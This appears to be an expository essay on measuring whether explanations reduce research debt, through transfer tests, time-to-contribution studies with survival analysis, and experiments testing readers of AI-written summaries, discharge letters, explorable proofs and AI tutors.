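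The boundary case is m = 1, where both factors are linear. Rescaling multiplies the resultant by λ × (1/λ) = 1, so fixing the resultant doesn't prevent rescaling. The square of the resultant is the discriminant of the product, which appears in the quadratic formula. A typical quadratic, whose discriminant isn't 1, therefore comes from no pairs, while one whose discriminant is 1 comes from infinitely many. A good answer explains why the formula m² − 1, which gives 0, is right for a typical quadratic but wrong when the discriminant is 1.

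The question should define the resultant. Otherwise, in a comparison of Tao's explanation with Gao's, which uses tangent lines, Gao's readers might fail only because they don't know the term. Readers also have to work without help, since an AI assistant would probably answer the question at once.

To test readers on a problem further from the text, the examiner could change the number system. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) works in a system where 2 equals 0. Alpöge's determinant of −2 is then 0, so his formulas no longer give a counterexample. The paper presents a different map, with determinant 1, and shows how to recover it by factoring a cubic with one coefficient fixed at 1. The examiner could ask readers of Tao's post which parts of his argument still work in this system. The three factors and the resultant do, but his coordinates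 don't, because they contain halves.

### When nobody solves the problem, or everybody does

Far transfer often fails to appear even after good teaching. Bransford and Schwartz quote the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who concluded that "Transfer is rare" and depends on how similar the two situations are. If hardly any readers solve a problem, the explanation may be bad, or perhaps no explanation would have helped.

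A group taught by an expert can help show whether readers failed because of the text or because the problem was too hard. The expert, who hasn't seen the test problem, teaches a few people the idea in person, taking as long as they need. If 70 per cent of them solve the problem but only 20 per cent of the text's readers do, the expert conveyed something the text didn't. If only 20 per cent of the expert's students solve it, the problem is probably too hard to be much of a test of the text.

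The expert's students should show that they can rebuild the original argument before they try the new problem. Bransford and Schwartz note that some reported failures of transfer involved learners who never had a proper chance to learn the material. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, adds that students may have learned something without recognising that it applies, or may recognise that it applies and still struggle to use it. An examiner can tell these cases apart with three tests. Readers who can't reconstruct the argument haven't learned it. Those who can, but need a hint to solve the new problem, failed to notice the connection. Those who can reconstruct it but fail even with the hint have trouble applying the idea.

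Markers can also mistake an unexpected solution for a failure. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* discusses Jean Lave's finding that educated adults did not use the methods they had learned at school to compare prices while shopping. This counts as no transfer under the classic definition, which requires people to repeat a procedure they have learned. A marker should accept any correct solution, but should also record whether it uses the text's idea, because a solution without that idea is weaker evidence that the explanation helped.

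Able readers cause the opposite problem. An experienced algebraist might answer 8 without having heard of Tao's post, so the examiner needs a group that tries the problem without any explanation. Suppose 40 per cent of that group solve it, and 55 per cent of a similar group solve it after reading the text. The explanation accounts for 15 of those 55 percentage points. Since 60 per cent of the readers would have failed without it, it helped a quarter of them.

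A pretest of relevant skills makes the comparison more precise, because the examiner can allow for what readers could already do. For the Jacobian problem, the examiner might ask what happens to a quadratic's discriminant when all its coefficients double. (It quadruples.) It is safer to leave the transfer problem itself out of the pretest, because trying a problem may change what people learn from a text they read afterwards. The students who worked with the memory data learned more from the lecture that followed. There didn't seem to be such an effect in Gick and Holyoak's study, where ten minutes' work on the tumour puzzle made people no more likely to notice that the fortress story was relevant to it.

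## Do newcomers start contributing sooner?

Time to contribution measures how long a newcomer to a research field takes to find a problem, solve it, and persuade people in the field that the work is good. A transfer test is narrower, since it takes an afternoon and the examiner chooses the problem. Time to contribution comes closer to measuring research debt than the other tests do, because it includes all the reading and puzzling that newcomers do before they can contribute. It is also the slowest and noisiest measure, because results take months or years to arrive and depend on the newcomer's supervisor, her other commitments and the speed of her referees as well as on what she read.

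### When the clock starts and stops

The clock should start on the day a newcomer receives the explanation, or the original paper if she is in the comparison group. Most of the available evidence comes from open-source software projects, where researchers usually start the clock later. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) identifies newcomers to a project by their first pull request, a proposed change to its code. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) counts the months from a newcomer's first commit (a recorded change) until she joins the project's core contributors. These dates are easy to find in a project's records, but by then the newcomer has already done the reading that a better explanation might have shortened, and people who read the documentation and gave up don't appear in the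 records.

A study could count a newcomer's first contribution as a proof that experts accept, code that a project merges, a replicated result or a paper. A replication usually comes sooner than a paper because the newcomer doesn't need a new idea. A paper is more convincing, but refereeing can add months that are unrelated to how well she understood her field. One remedy is to count the paper only once a journal accepts it, but to use the date she submitted it.

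The event also needs a quality threshold, since a merged change might only correct a spelling mistake. Ouf and Guizani set a high one. They define core contributors as the smallest group of people responsible for 80 per cent of a project's commits, and only about one newcomer in nine joined that group.

The standard for accepting contributions can change during a study. Hoshikawa and colleagues examined 1,117 pull requests in which newcomers worked on a "good first issue", a task maintainers label as suitable for beginners. Projects merged 61.9 per cent of them in the year to June 2023, but 42.2 per cent in the year to June 2025. The submissions may have got worse or the maintainers stricter. In either case, newcomers would have waited longer for their first merged change even if the documentation had stayed the same. A trial therefore needs judges who apply one written standard throughout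 and don't know which text each newcomer read.

### Newcomers who haven't contributed yet

Some newcomers will not have contributed by the time a study ends, and leaving them out makes the field look easier to enter than it is. Suppose a study follows five newcomers. Three contribute, at months 3, 5 and 8. The study stops following the other two at months 6 and 9, perhaps because they joined late and it ended, and neither has contributed by then. The three contributors took 5.3 months on average, but that average excludes two people who had each waited longer.

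Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, counts these two for as long as they were under observation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate starts with everyone still waiting to contribute. Each time somebody contributes, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of people under observation who did not contribute at that moment.

| Month | Event | Waiting just before | Estimated share still waiting |
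|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One contributes | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 5 | One contributes | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 6 | One leaves observation | 3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | One contributes | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 9 | One leaves observation | 1 | 0.3 |

The share first falls below one half at month 8, so the median time to contribution is 8 months.

Researchers often compare two groups using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means that newcomers in one group who have not yet contributed are starting to do so at 1.5 times the rate of those in the other. With two equal groups, the standard formula requires about 190 first contributions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ratio of 1.5 as statistically significant. If 70 per cent of newcomers contribute during the study, the study needs about 270 newcomers. With Ouf and Guizani's threshold, it would need about 1,750.

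The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who leave observation would have gone on to contribute at the same rate as those who stay. This is reasonable if they left because the study ended, but not if they gave up. Suppose the newcomer who left at month 6 had abandoned the field. She would still not have contributed by month 8, so the share still waiting would be two out of five, or 0.4, instead of 0.3. A discouraging text could seem to make people contribute sooner if struggling readers quit early and drop out of the count. Researchers should record why people leave and report how many gave up in each group.

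### Do researchers start later than they used to?

The economist Benjamin Jones has looked for signs that entering research has become harder over the past century. He argues that knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. This "burden of knowledge" should make people start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams.

Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that great innovators were starting their productive careers later and not making up for it by producing more after early middle age. The change was closely related to the age at which they finished their doctorates. *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says the average age of great achievement rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight years after Jones adjusted for nationality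 and field. The summary also mentions a similar rise in inventors' age at first patent. Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, found that economists' age at first publication had also risen, in data covering 45 years.

Other data don't fit so well. Jung and Ejermo (2014), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, used records of all Swedish inventors and were surprised to find that their average age was falling in every area of technology, even though they were becoming more educated. They suggest that knowledge may go out of date faster, that new technologies may have created opportunities, or that people may have become readier to patent. The last two could lead people to patent earlier without anyone learning faster.

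Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) estimate in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* that the typical team grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, based on a sample of articles in six fields. Individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics, but the range on which established researchers had published hardly changed, so larger teams don't necessarily mean that researchers have become more specialised. The study included only researchers with at least three earlier publications, so it is more informative about specialisation than about how long newcomers take to start contributing.

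Beginners may also have an advantage. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with a high proportion of beginners tend to produce more disruptive papers, roughly those that later authors cite instead of earlier work. It suggests this may be because beginners haven't yet absorbed all of their field's accepted beliefs. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that more reading always leads to better contributions.

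The essay *against the burden of knowledge*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that new theories often make old knowledge unnecessary. Its main example is Ptolemy's model of the planets, which took a lifetime of study to improve until Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. A commenter objects that whoever develops a new theory still has to master the old one to show why the new one is better. That seems right about Copernicus, but the students who came after him could skip most of Ptolemy. Olah and Carter similarly say that good distillation often changes the idea itself.

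The burden of knowledge is everything a newcomer has to learn, and research debt is the part of it that better explanations could remove. Trends in age don't separate the two and may reflect neither. The same essay suggests that careers may start later because universities and funders keep adding hurdles and favour established researchers. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare newcomers who had it with similar newcomers who didn't.

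### Newcomers to open-source projects

Open-source projects are convenient for such comparisons because they keep public records of who contributed what and when. About half of their newcomers contribute only once.

Ouf and Guizani studied 2,001 people who joined 330 projects through organised events. Some events, such as Google Summer of Code, provide a mentor for several months, while others, such as Hacktoberfest, mainly reward people for submitting code. The researchers matched each person with someone who had joined the same project independently and made a similar number of commits. Of those who came through events, 12.1 per cent became core contributors, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. The event participants also stayed longer, for a median of 8.2 months against 4.8, and their rate of leaving at any given time was 38 per cent lower (hazard ratio 0.62).

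Among people who reached the core, those from events took a median of 7.5 months and the others 9.0. These medians leave out the roughly nine in ten people who never reached the core, so they have the same flaw as the 5.3-month average in the example above, even though they look like the most important result for research debt. The survival analysis of reaching the core does include those people. It compares the two kinds of event, and people with mentors became core contributors at 1.52 times the rate of people without.

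Matching people on their number of commits is also a weakness. They were all new to their projects, so they must have made those commits after joining, and the matching could hide any effect the events had on how many commits people made. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than three commits, and therefore most of the people who found the project too hard to enter.

The evidence that mentoring helps newcomers is mixed. *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013), a preliminary study of students joining nine projects, reports that mentoring was important. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) cites research in which newcomers who received a reply within 48 hours were more likely to participate later, although maintainers may reply faster to people who look promising. Ouf and Guizani cite a study by Labuschagne and Holmes in which people who joined Mozilla through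 its support programmes were half as likely to become long-term members, perhaps because the programmes attracted people who were less sure of themselves. *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor* (2024) warns that most advice on welcoming newcomers comes from a few projects and could do harm elsewhere.

Fewer experiments have tested documentation. Many projects have a file called CONTRIBUTING, which explains how to choose a task, set up the software and submit a change. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) argues that more complete and accurate files would help newcomers, because these steps are among the obstacles to a first contribution. But the steps are procedural, and a newcomer could complete them all without knowing why the program works.

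The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a randomised test of the Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial game that volunteers and staff built to teach new editors how to cite sources, write neutrally and communicate with other editors. Researchers picked 1,967 new accounts that seemed to be editing in good faith and invited a random 1,751 of them to play. People who played said they liked the game and found it useful. But over the next six months, neither the invitation nor playing the game had a significant effect on how many edits people made or how long their text survived.

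Only 386 of the people invited, or 22 per cent, played any of the game. If it had led each player to make 20 per cent more edits, the average across everyone invited would have risen by only about 4 per cent. The study could easily have missed a rise that small, with just 216 people in the uninvited group. Still, readers' approval again did not predict what they did next. The researchers suggest that a friendly tutorial might not make up for hostile treatment by experienced editors, which no explanation of the rules would fix.

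### Separating the explanation from everything else

People choose what they read, and those who seek out good explanations may be keener or better connected than those who don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind in a study that followed 802 developers at a software company as it introduced AI coding tools. Before the early adopters started using the tools, they were already producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. Anyone who compared users with non-users would have attributed this existing difference to the tools.

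Newcomers to a field might start contributing sooner than their predecessors whether or not they read an explanation of it. People tend to write explanations when a field is becoming fashionable, which is also when money, software and easy problems are plentiful.

Random assignment within a training cohort deals with both problems. Suppose a doctoral programme gives a random half of its 60 new students the explanation and the rest the original paper. Both halves are equally keen on average and enter the same field in the same year. But if 42 students contribute before the study ends, the trial would reliably detect an effect only if the explanation more than doubled the rate of contribution. Several programmes would have to pool their students to reliably detect a smaller effect.

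A supervisor who spends an hour a week with a student can explain whatever the paper left out, so the two groups may start contributing equally soon even if one text is much better. Researchers should record these extra hours, because they are part of the debt. Each mentor should also have students from both groups, so that a good mentor doesn't make one text look better. Students who share an office are likely to share the explanation too, which is hard to prevent.

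Researchers can avoid the sharing problem by randomising topics instead of people. For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) commissioned encyclopedia articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, then published a random half and held back the rest. According to Zastrow (2017), doctoral students wrote the 43 chemistry articles, and the chosen half went online in January 2015. Wording from the published articles later appeared more often in scientific papers than wording from those held back. Thompson and Hanley estimate that Wikipedia influences about one in 300 words in related journal articles, and that researchers with less access to journals benefit most.

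Borrowed wording doesn't show that anyone understood the chemistry or entered the field sooner, but the same design would work well for studying research debt. An organisation with explanations of 40 topics could publish a random 20 now and the other 20 in a year, and record when newcomers to each topic make their first contribution. A field-wide change, such as a new journal, would affect both sets. No topic would go without its explanation for more than a year.

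A good explanation may attract people who would never have attempted the original. If they are slower than the usual newcomers, the average time to contribution could rise even though the explanation saved everyone work. It is therefore better to enrol newcomers in topics before publishing any explanations. Newcomers to the same topic also share its problems and referees, so 400 people spread across 40 topics provide much less information than 400 independent people.

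If explanations are released in stages, topics that have just received one should be compared with topics that still lack one. Topics that received theirs earlier may still be improving, which would distort the result. The choice of comparison changed the estimate in He and colleagues' data, where developers had adopted AI at different times. Their simplest estimate was that adoption raised a developer's output by about 42 per cent. When they compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, one method gave 14 per cent, which was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think such methods understate an effect that grows with use, and they don't claim to know its exact size.

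### Contributing through a tool

AI assistance is now the biggest confound, because a newcomer can use it to write an acceptable contribution that she doesn't understand. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month early that year and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that the tools multiplied each adopter's output by 1.46, with company-wide changes accounting for much of the rest of the increase.

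Output rose most among managers, by about 86 per cent when they adopted AI. He and his colleagues suggest that the tools allowed managers who had written little code to contribute more. A study of time to contribution would not distinguish these managers from newcomers who had read an excellent explanation.

Acceptance also became less meaningful, because the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not drop suddenly. But none of these figures measures whether the developers understood what they had submitted.

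Some evidence suggests that they might not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) raises a related concern that AI agents could take over the small tasks on which newcomers usually learn. Organisers of coding events report that maintainers already spend mentoring time checking unverified AI submissions.

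A field may reasonably welcome good AI-assisted work even if the people who produce it don't understand it. *against the burden of knowledge* points out that a software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning how to build one, and that scientists rely on electron microscopes they couldn't make. But a trial would be wrong to credit an explanation for what the tool did. Somebody also has to understand the work well enough to notice when the tool fails.

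The trial would be more informative if it gave both groups the same AI tools, recorded how much they used them, and required each newcomer to defend her contribution in person. Banning AI for the whole trial would make the result less useful, since few newcomers now work without it. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI, much as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. They would need to know its design and the code's behaviour thoroughly and its findings well, but they wouldn't have to explain things about AI models that nobody in the industry understands.

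A team would pass the audit as long as somebody on it understood each important part. In a trial, the newcomer has to answer for herself, because otherwise she could just relay what her colleagues know. The defence is a teach-back about her own work, so the listener should be ready to ask unscripted questions.

The clock then stops at the first accepted contribution that the newcomer can defend. In the earlier example of five newcomers, suppose the one who contributed at month 3 had relied on an AI tool and couldn't explain the result. She first defends a piece of work at month 10, and nothing changes for the others. The Kaplan–Meier estimate falls to 0.8 at month 5, 0.53 at month 8 and zero at month 10, so the median rises from 8 months to 10. Reporting both medians would show how much of the apparent speed came from contributions that newcomers couldn't yet explain.

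A newcomer can rehearse a defence, perhaps with the AI that did the work. An unaided follow-up task is harder to prepare for, and *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* suggests using such tasks to check whether contributors can apply what they learned. An examiner might plant a bug in the newcomer's merged code and ask her to find it, or remove a hypothesis from her lemma and ask which line of the proof fails. Both groups should get the task the same length of time after contributing, preferably a few weeks.

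## What happens when readers of AI-written explanations are tested?

Newcomers to a field can also ask an AI to explain it, and by 2026 researchers had begun to test people who had read such explanations. Readers usually scored higher with an AI rewrite of a difficult text than with the original. The results were less consistent when the alternative was already a good explanation, or when people used a chatbot for work that would have taught them something. Nearly all the readers were laypeople, patients or students, so this is only indirect evidence about research debt.

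### Simplifying texts written for experts

The largest test comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short texts from six areas, including biomedical papers, law and finance. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and excluded anyone who had studied the subject. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each text without seeing the simplified versions, so they couldn't have tailored the questions to those versions.

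Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 per cent of the questions correctly, against 44.3 per cent for readers of the originals. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would give 20 per cent. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 30 per cent of the answers after reading the originals and 35 per cent after reading the simplified texts. The gain in correct answers was much larger for biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points, and tended to be larger on questions that readers of the originals found hard.

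Only some readers could look back at the text while they answered. Taking the text away lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the simplified versions kept their lead of about 4 points. The lead therefore didn't depend on looking things up. But everyone answered straight after reading, so the study doesn't show how long the lead lasted.

Readers also found the simplified texts easier and felt more confident in their answers, though their confidence may not always have been justified. The paper's abstract lists gains for four of the six subjects: 14.6 points for biomedicine, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace/computer science, and 3.5 for law. If the overall gain of 3.9 points weights all six subjects equally, scores in the other two, biology and literature, must have fallen by about 2 points on average. Yet confidence rose significantly in both. The subjects may not have been weighted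 equally, and a drop that small could be chance, but an apparent distillation would also raise confidence without raising scores.

Hospital discharge notes, written mainly for other doctors when a patient leaves, are another kind of expert text that laypeople have to read. Three research teams had GPT-4 rewrite such notes for patients. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, tested patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, tested actors whom German medical schools train to play patients. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, ran two studies in Italy. None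 of the teams gave a delayed test.

| Study | Readers | Measure | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 patients | Average score out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Holderried and colleagues | 48 patient actors | Key points fully stated, with the letter in view | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Bert and colleagues, general public | 341 adults | Median score out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bert and colleagues, students | 791 medical and nursing students | Median score out of 6 | 3 | 4 |

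Patients in the Duke study got more right with the rewritten notes in about half the time, spending an average of 158 seconds on a rewritten note and 324 on an original. This is close to a measurement of research debt, but the patients stopped when they chose to, not when they reached a fixed criterion. They also read standard notes about other people rather than their own. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree, so the averages may not hold for all patients.

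The German result depends partly on how the researchers handled omissions. GPT-4's letters left out five of the 72 points that patients needed to know, and the researchers excluded those five from the scores for both versions. About 16 people read each letter, so this removed about 80 answers per version. If readers of the originals had stated these points at their usual rate, and readers of the GPT-4 letters had stated none of them, including the points would have lowered GPT-4's figure to about 42.5 per cent and cut its lead from 7 percentage points to 4. Excluding them makes sense for testing how clearly a letter presents what it contains. But a test of research debt should count omissions, because a reader of research has to recover whatever the explanation leaves out.

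An explanation can seem complete while leaving out something important. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of AI-written science news, compares articles by a baseline model with articles by a version that had further training. In the study's examples, the baseline articles are often on the right topic but omit a negative finding, a numerical comparison or part of a mechanism, so readers can't answer the question about that point from the article.

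Bert and colleagues assigned people to letters by whether their age was odd or even. This isn't random, but it is hard to see how it would favour either letter. In their study of the general public, after adjustment for other differences, the GPT-4 letter raised scores by 1.67 points among people with no healthcare background and by only 0.46 among those with one. People who already know what "dyspnoea" means gain little when a letter says "shortness of breath" instead. Researchers reading a paper in their own field may likewise gain little from plainer words, because they are more likely to get stuck on the crux than on the vocabulary.

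### Competing with a summary for the public

It is harder for an AI rewrite to improve on a text that somebody wrote for the same readers. In a study by Guo and colleagues, for example, readers answered more questions correctly after human-written summaries than after GPT-4's. In a later study, which Yue Guo also worked on, people could question the AI first, and the result favoured the AI.

For *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited people without medical training. Each participant read three expert-written plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a personal summary from the scientific abstract. After each summary, participants answered questions that GPT-4o had drafted and medical experts had selected.

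The 50 people who finished scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 with the AI and 9.03 with the experts' summaries. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.21 to 1.39 points, so the gain could be very small or fairly large. Twenty-seven people did better with the AI, 13 did worse and ten did equally well. Ten people got full marks with the AI, so a harder test might have shown a larger difference.

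Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Chan and colleagues looked for steady improvement within each half of the study and didn't find it, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The AI summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words to the experts' 398, and the conversation gave people extra time with the material. The study compares an expert's summary with a conversation followed by a tailored summary, so it can't show which of the differences between them helped.

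People rated the AI summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including clarity and faithfulness to the source. Their scores were also higher on average with the AI summaries. But ratings had almost no correlation with scores (0.08 at most), so a person's rating didn't indicate how much they had understood.

Personalising a summary may make it less accurate. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also checked any background that the summaries added against passages from the medical literature. The background in its own summaries scored 0.64 without the reader's profile and 0.51 with it, on a scale where 1 means fully supported. The checker saw only five passages per claim, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Still, personalised summaries seem to contain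 more claims that their readers can't easily check.

Another problem is bias. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received the reader's profile as a first-person story, the checker flagged 6.5 per cent of its summaries for biased statements about social groups. The checker flagged none of GPT-4o's summaries and none of those it had written itself. These figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures, because the checker agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60 per cent of the summaries they examined for bias.

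Some people were misled by their conversations with the chatbot. One participant asked about programmes to improve children's health in childcare centres, and the chatbot described what such programmes usually include. The review had found little or no effect on diet or physical activity, but the participant chose the opposite answers. Another asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, then missed several questions about whether the treatments worked, and scored three points lower than with the experts' summaries. A newcomer to a research field could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot to explain every unfamiliar term in a proof but never asking why the proof works.

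### Proofs that readers can run

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested AI help with mathematical proofs, which are closer to research than health summaries are. Their system takes a written proof, has Anthropic's Claude write a matching version in Lean, and links the two. A reader can choose a number and see each step of the written proof worked out for that number, with values computed by running the Lean version. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it relies on. If the number doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions, the system marks the steps that fail.

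One of the theorems in the study was that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always 1 less than a perfect square. In symbols, this number is a square for every n:

**n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1**

The proof multiplies the outer pair to get p = n² + 3n and the inner pair to get n² + 3n + 2, which is p + 2. The whole expression is then p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². For n = 1, the expression is 24 + 1 = 25.

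Sixteen computer science undergraduates each studied two pairs of related theorems for 15 minutes per pair. They used the explorable version for one pair, and an ordinary written proof with Google's Gemini chatbot for the other. Later in the same session they answered questions from memory. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after the explorable proofs and 1.67 after the written proofs with the chatbot. An instructor compared their descriptions of the proofs without knowing which tool they had used, and preferred those from the explorable version in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90 per cent for the other. But the students were no better at putting shuffled steps in order after using the explorable version than after using the written proof and chatbot.

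One question asked how the theorem could be generalised, which makes it a near transfer problem. If the four numbers go up by 2 instead of 1, as in 1, 3, 5 and 7, the outer pair multiplies to 7 and the inner pair to 15, a difference of 8. Adding the square of half that difference to the product of all four numbers gives 105 + 16 = 121, which is 11². A student who had used the explorable version wrote that the added constant has to change with the spacing. A student who had used the chatbot thought that adding 1 would always work, but 105 + 1 = 106 is not a square. Each student had the median score among those who used the same tool, so the contrast seems fairly typical.

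Every student used both tools, so differences in ability can't easily explain the result, and it is probably not due to chance. But only eight students used each tool on each pair of theorems, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One graduate student marked all the answers for correctness. The instructor favoured descriptions in precise algebra, which the explorable version displays at every step, so part of the instructor's preference may have been for notation that students had just seen.

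Both tools used AI, so the study can't show whether AI helps people understand proofs. It doesn't isolate the benefit of Lean either. Students looked at an average of 10.8 worked examples with the explorable version but asked Gemini an average of only 2.8 questions, and one student asked none. Kambhamettu and colleagues accept that the speed of trying examples may have mattered more than the formal proof behind them, although they argue that the formal proof made it so quick. They also note that they didn't measure long-term retention, transfer to new problems or the ability to construct related proofs. The results justify a larger trial with short undergraduate proofs, but they don't show whether the explorable version would help readers understand a 62-page argument about equations with solutions in fractions.

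### Chatbots that do the exercise

People who use an AI while they work on a problem can get the answer without learning how to find it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a third with their usual materials and no AI. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, and the hint group scored 127 per cent higher. On a later exam that all three groups took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had never used it, and the hint group did about as well as that group.

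*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar loss among programmers. In its main experiment, 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library they didn't know, either with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

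Reading with a chatbot may carry the same risk. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues in which high-school students studied texts for a test three days later. Students who only asked a chatbot about the text did worse than those who took notes, whether or not the note-takers also had a chatbot. Yet students enjoyed using the chatbot alone more and said it took less effort.

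Joshi and Vogel's own experiments suggest that the form of AI help doesn't always matter. They had people read articles of about 500 words and add margin notes with varying amounts of help from GPT-4.1 mini, from notes written entirely by the AI to notes written without it. Two hours later, readers had a minute to answer six questions without the article. The amount of AI help made no measurable difference to their scores. The articles were suitable for 13-year-olds, though, so adults may have understood them well enough without putting much work into the notes. Readers of a difficult proof have much more to work out for themselves, and handing that work to an AI could hurt their understanding more.

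Harvard researchers got a much better result from an AI tutor they had designed for a physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 students study one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class with group work. Between the tests before and after each lesson, the median student gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, typically in less time. This was a demanding comparison, because Harvard students had learned more from group work than from lectures in Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment. But students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the gain could have faded.

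The Harvard tutor had correct worked solutions. Its instructions were to reveal them one step at a time, so students had to think about each step before they saw the next. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey would give students the answer, which was sometimes wrong. Limiting it to hints prevented the loss on the exam but did not produce a gain. Another difference is that the Harvard tutor taught new material, while the Turkish students used AI only to practise after a lesson from a teacher.

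### Why the results differ

A discharge note is easy to improve on for patients, because the original was never meant for them. Comparing an AI explanation with the original is still fair, because the original paper is often the only account of a new research result. If readers understand the AI explanation better than the paper, it has saved them work, even if a good human writer would have saved them more. Once somebody has written a good exposition, the AI explanation needs to be better than that too. *RELAY* is the only one of these studies in which readers understood more from an AI than from a text that experts had written for them.

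It also matters which work the AI does for the reader. Kambhamettu and colleagues distinguish incidental difficulty, such as keeping track of values in a calculation, from the essential difficulty of seeing why a step holds. An AI that defines abbreviations or does arithmetic removes incidental difficulty for most readers. One that solves the practice problem also removes the reasoning the problem was meant to teach. Which difficulties are essential depends on the reader. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that doing substitutions by hand may help a novice become fluent with symbols but is only a chore for a mathematician.

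Testing people while they can still use the AI can reverse the ranking. In Turkey, students with the ordinary chatbot did better than students with the usual materials during practice, but worse on the exam, which they took without it. Leaving a written text in view causes a milder problem, because readers can search it for answers without understanding it. Guidroz and colleagues saw this with long texts in pilot tests and switched to shorter ones. Readers of the simplified versions then had about the same advantage whether or not they could see the text. Taking the text away therefore doesn't always change the result, but researchers can only find out by testing readers both ways.

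Even a test from memory can miss a misunderstanding if its questions cover only what the text contains. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about charts that explained why an AI model had approved or refused a credit application. People generally read the charts correctly, but when asked for information that a chart couldn't provide, they often made assumptions and answered anyway. Giving them more charts didn't reliably correct this. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot that told them what a chart couldn't show, and then offered one that could, made them better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The charts explained a model's decisions, not research, but a reader of a smooth summary of a theorem could just as easily assume that the theorem covers a case it doesn't.

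### Researchers reading new results

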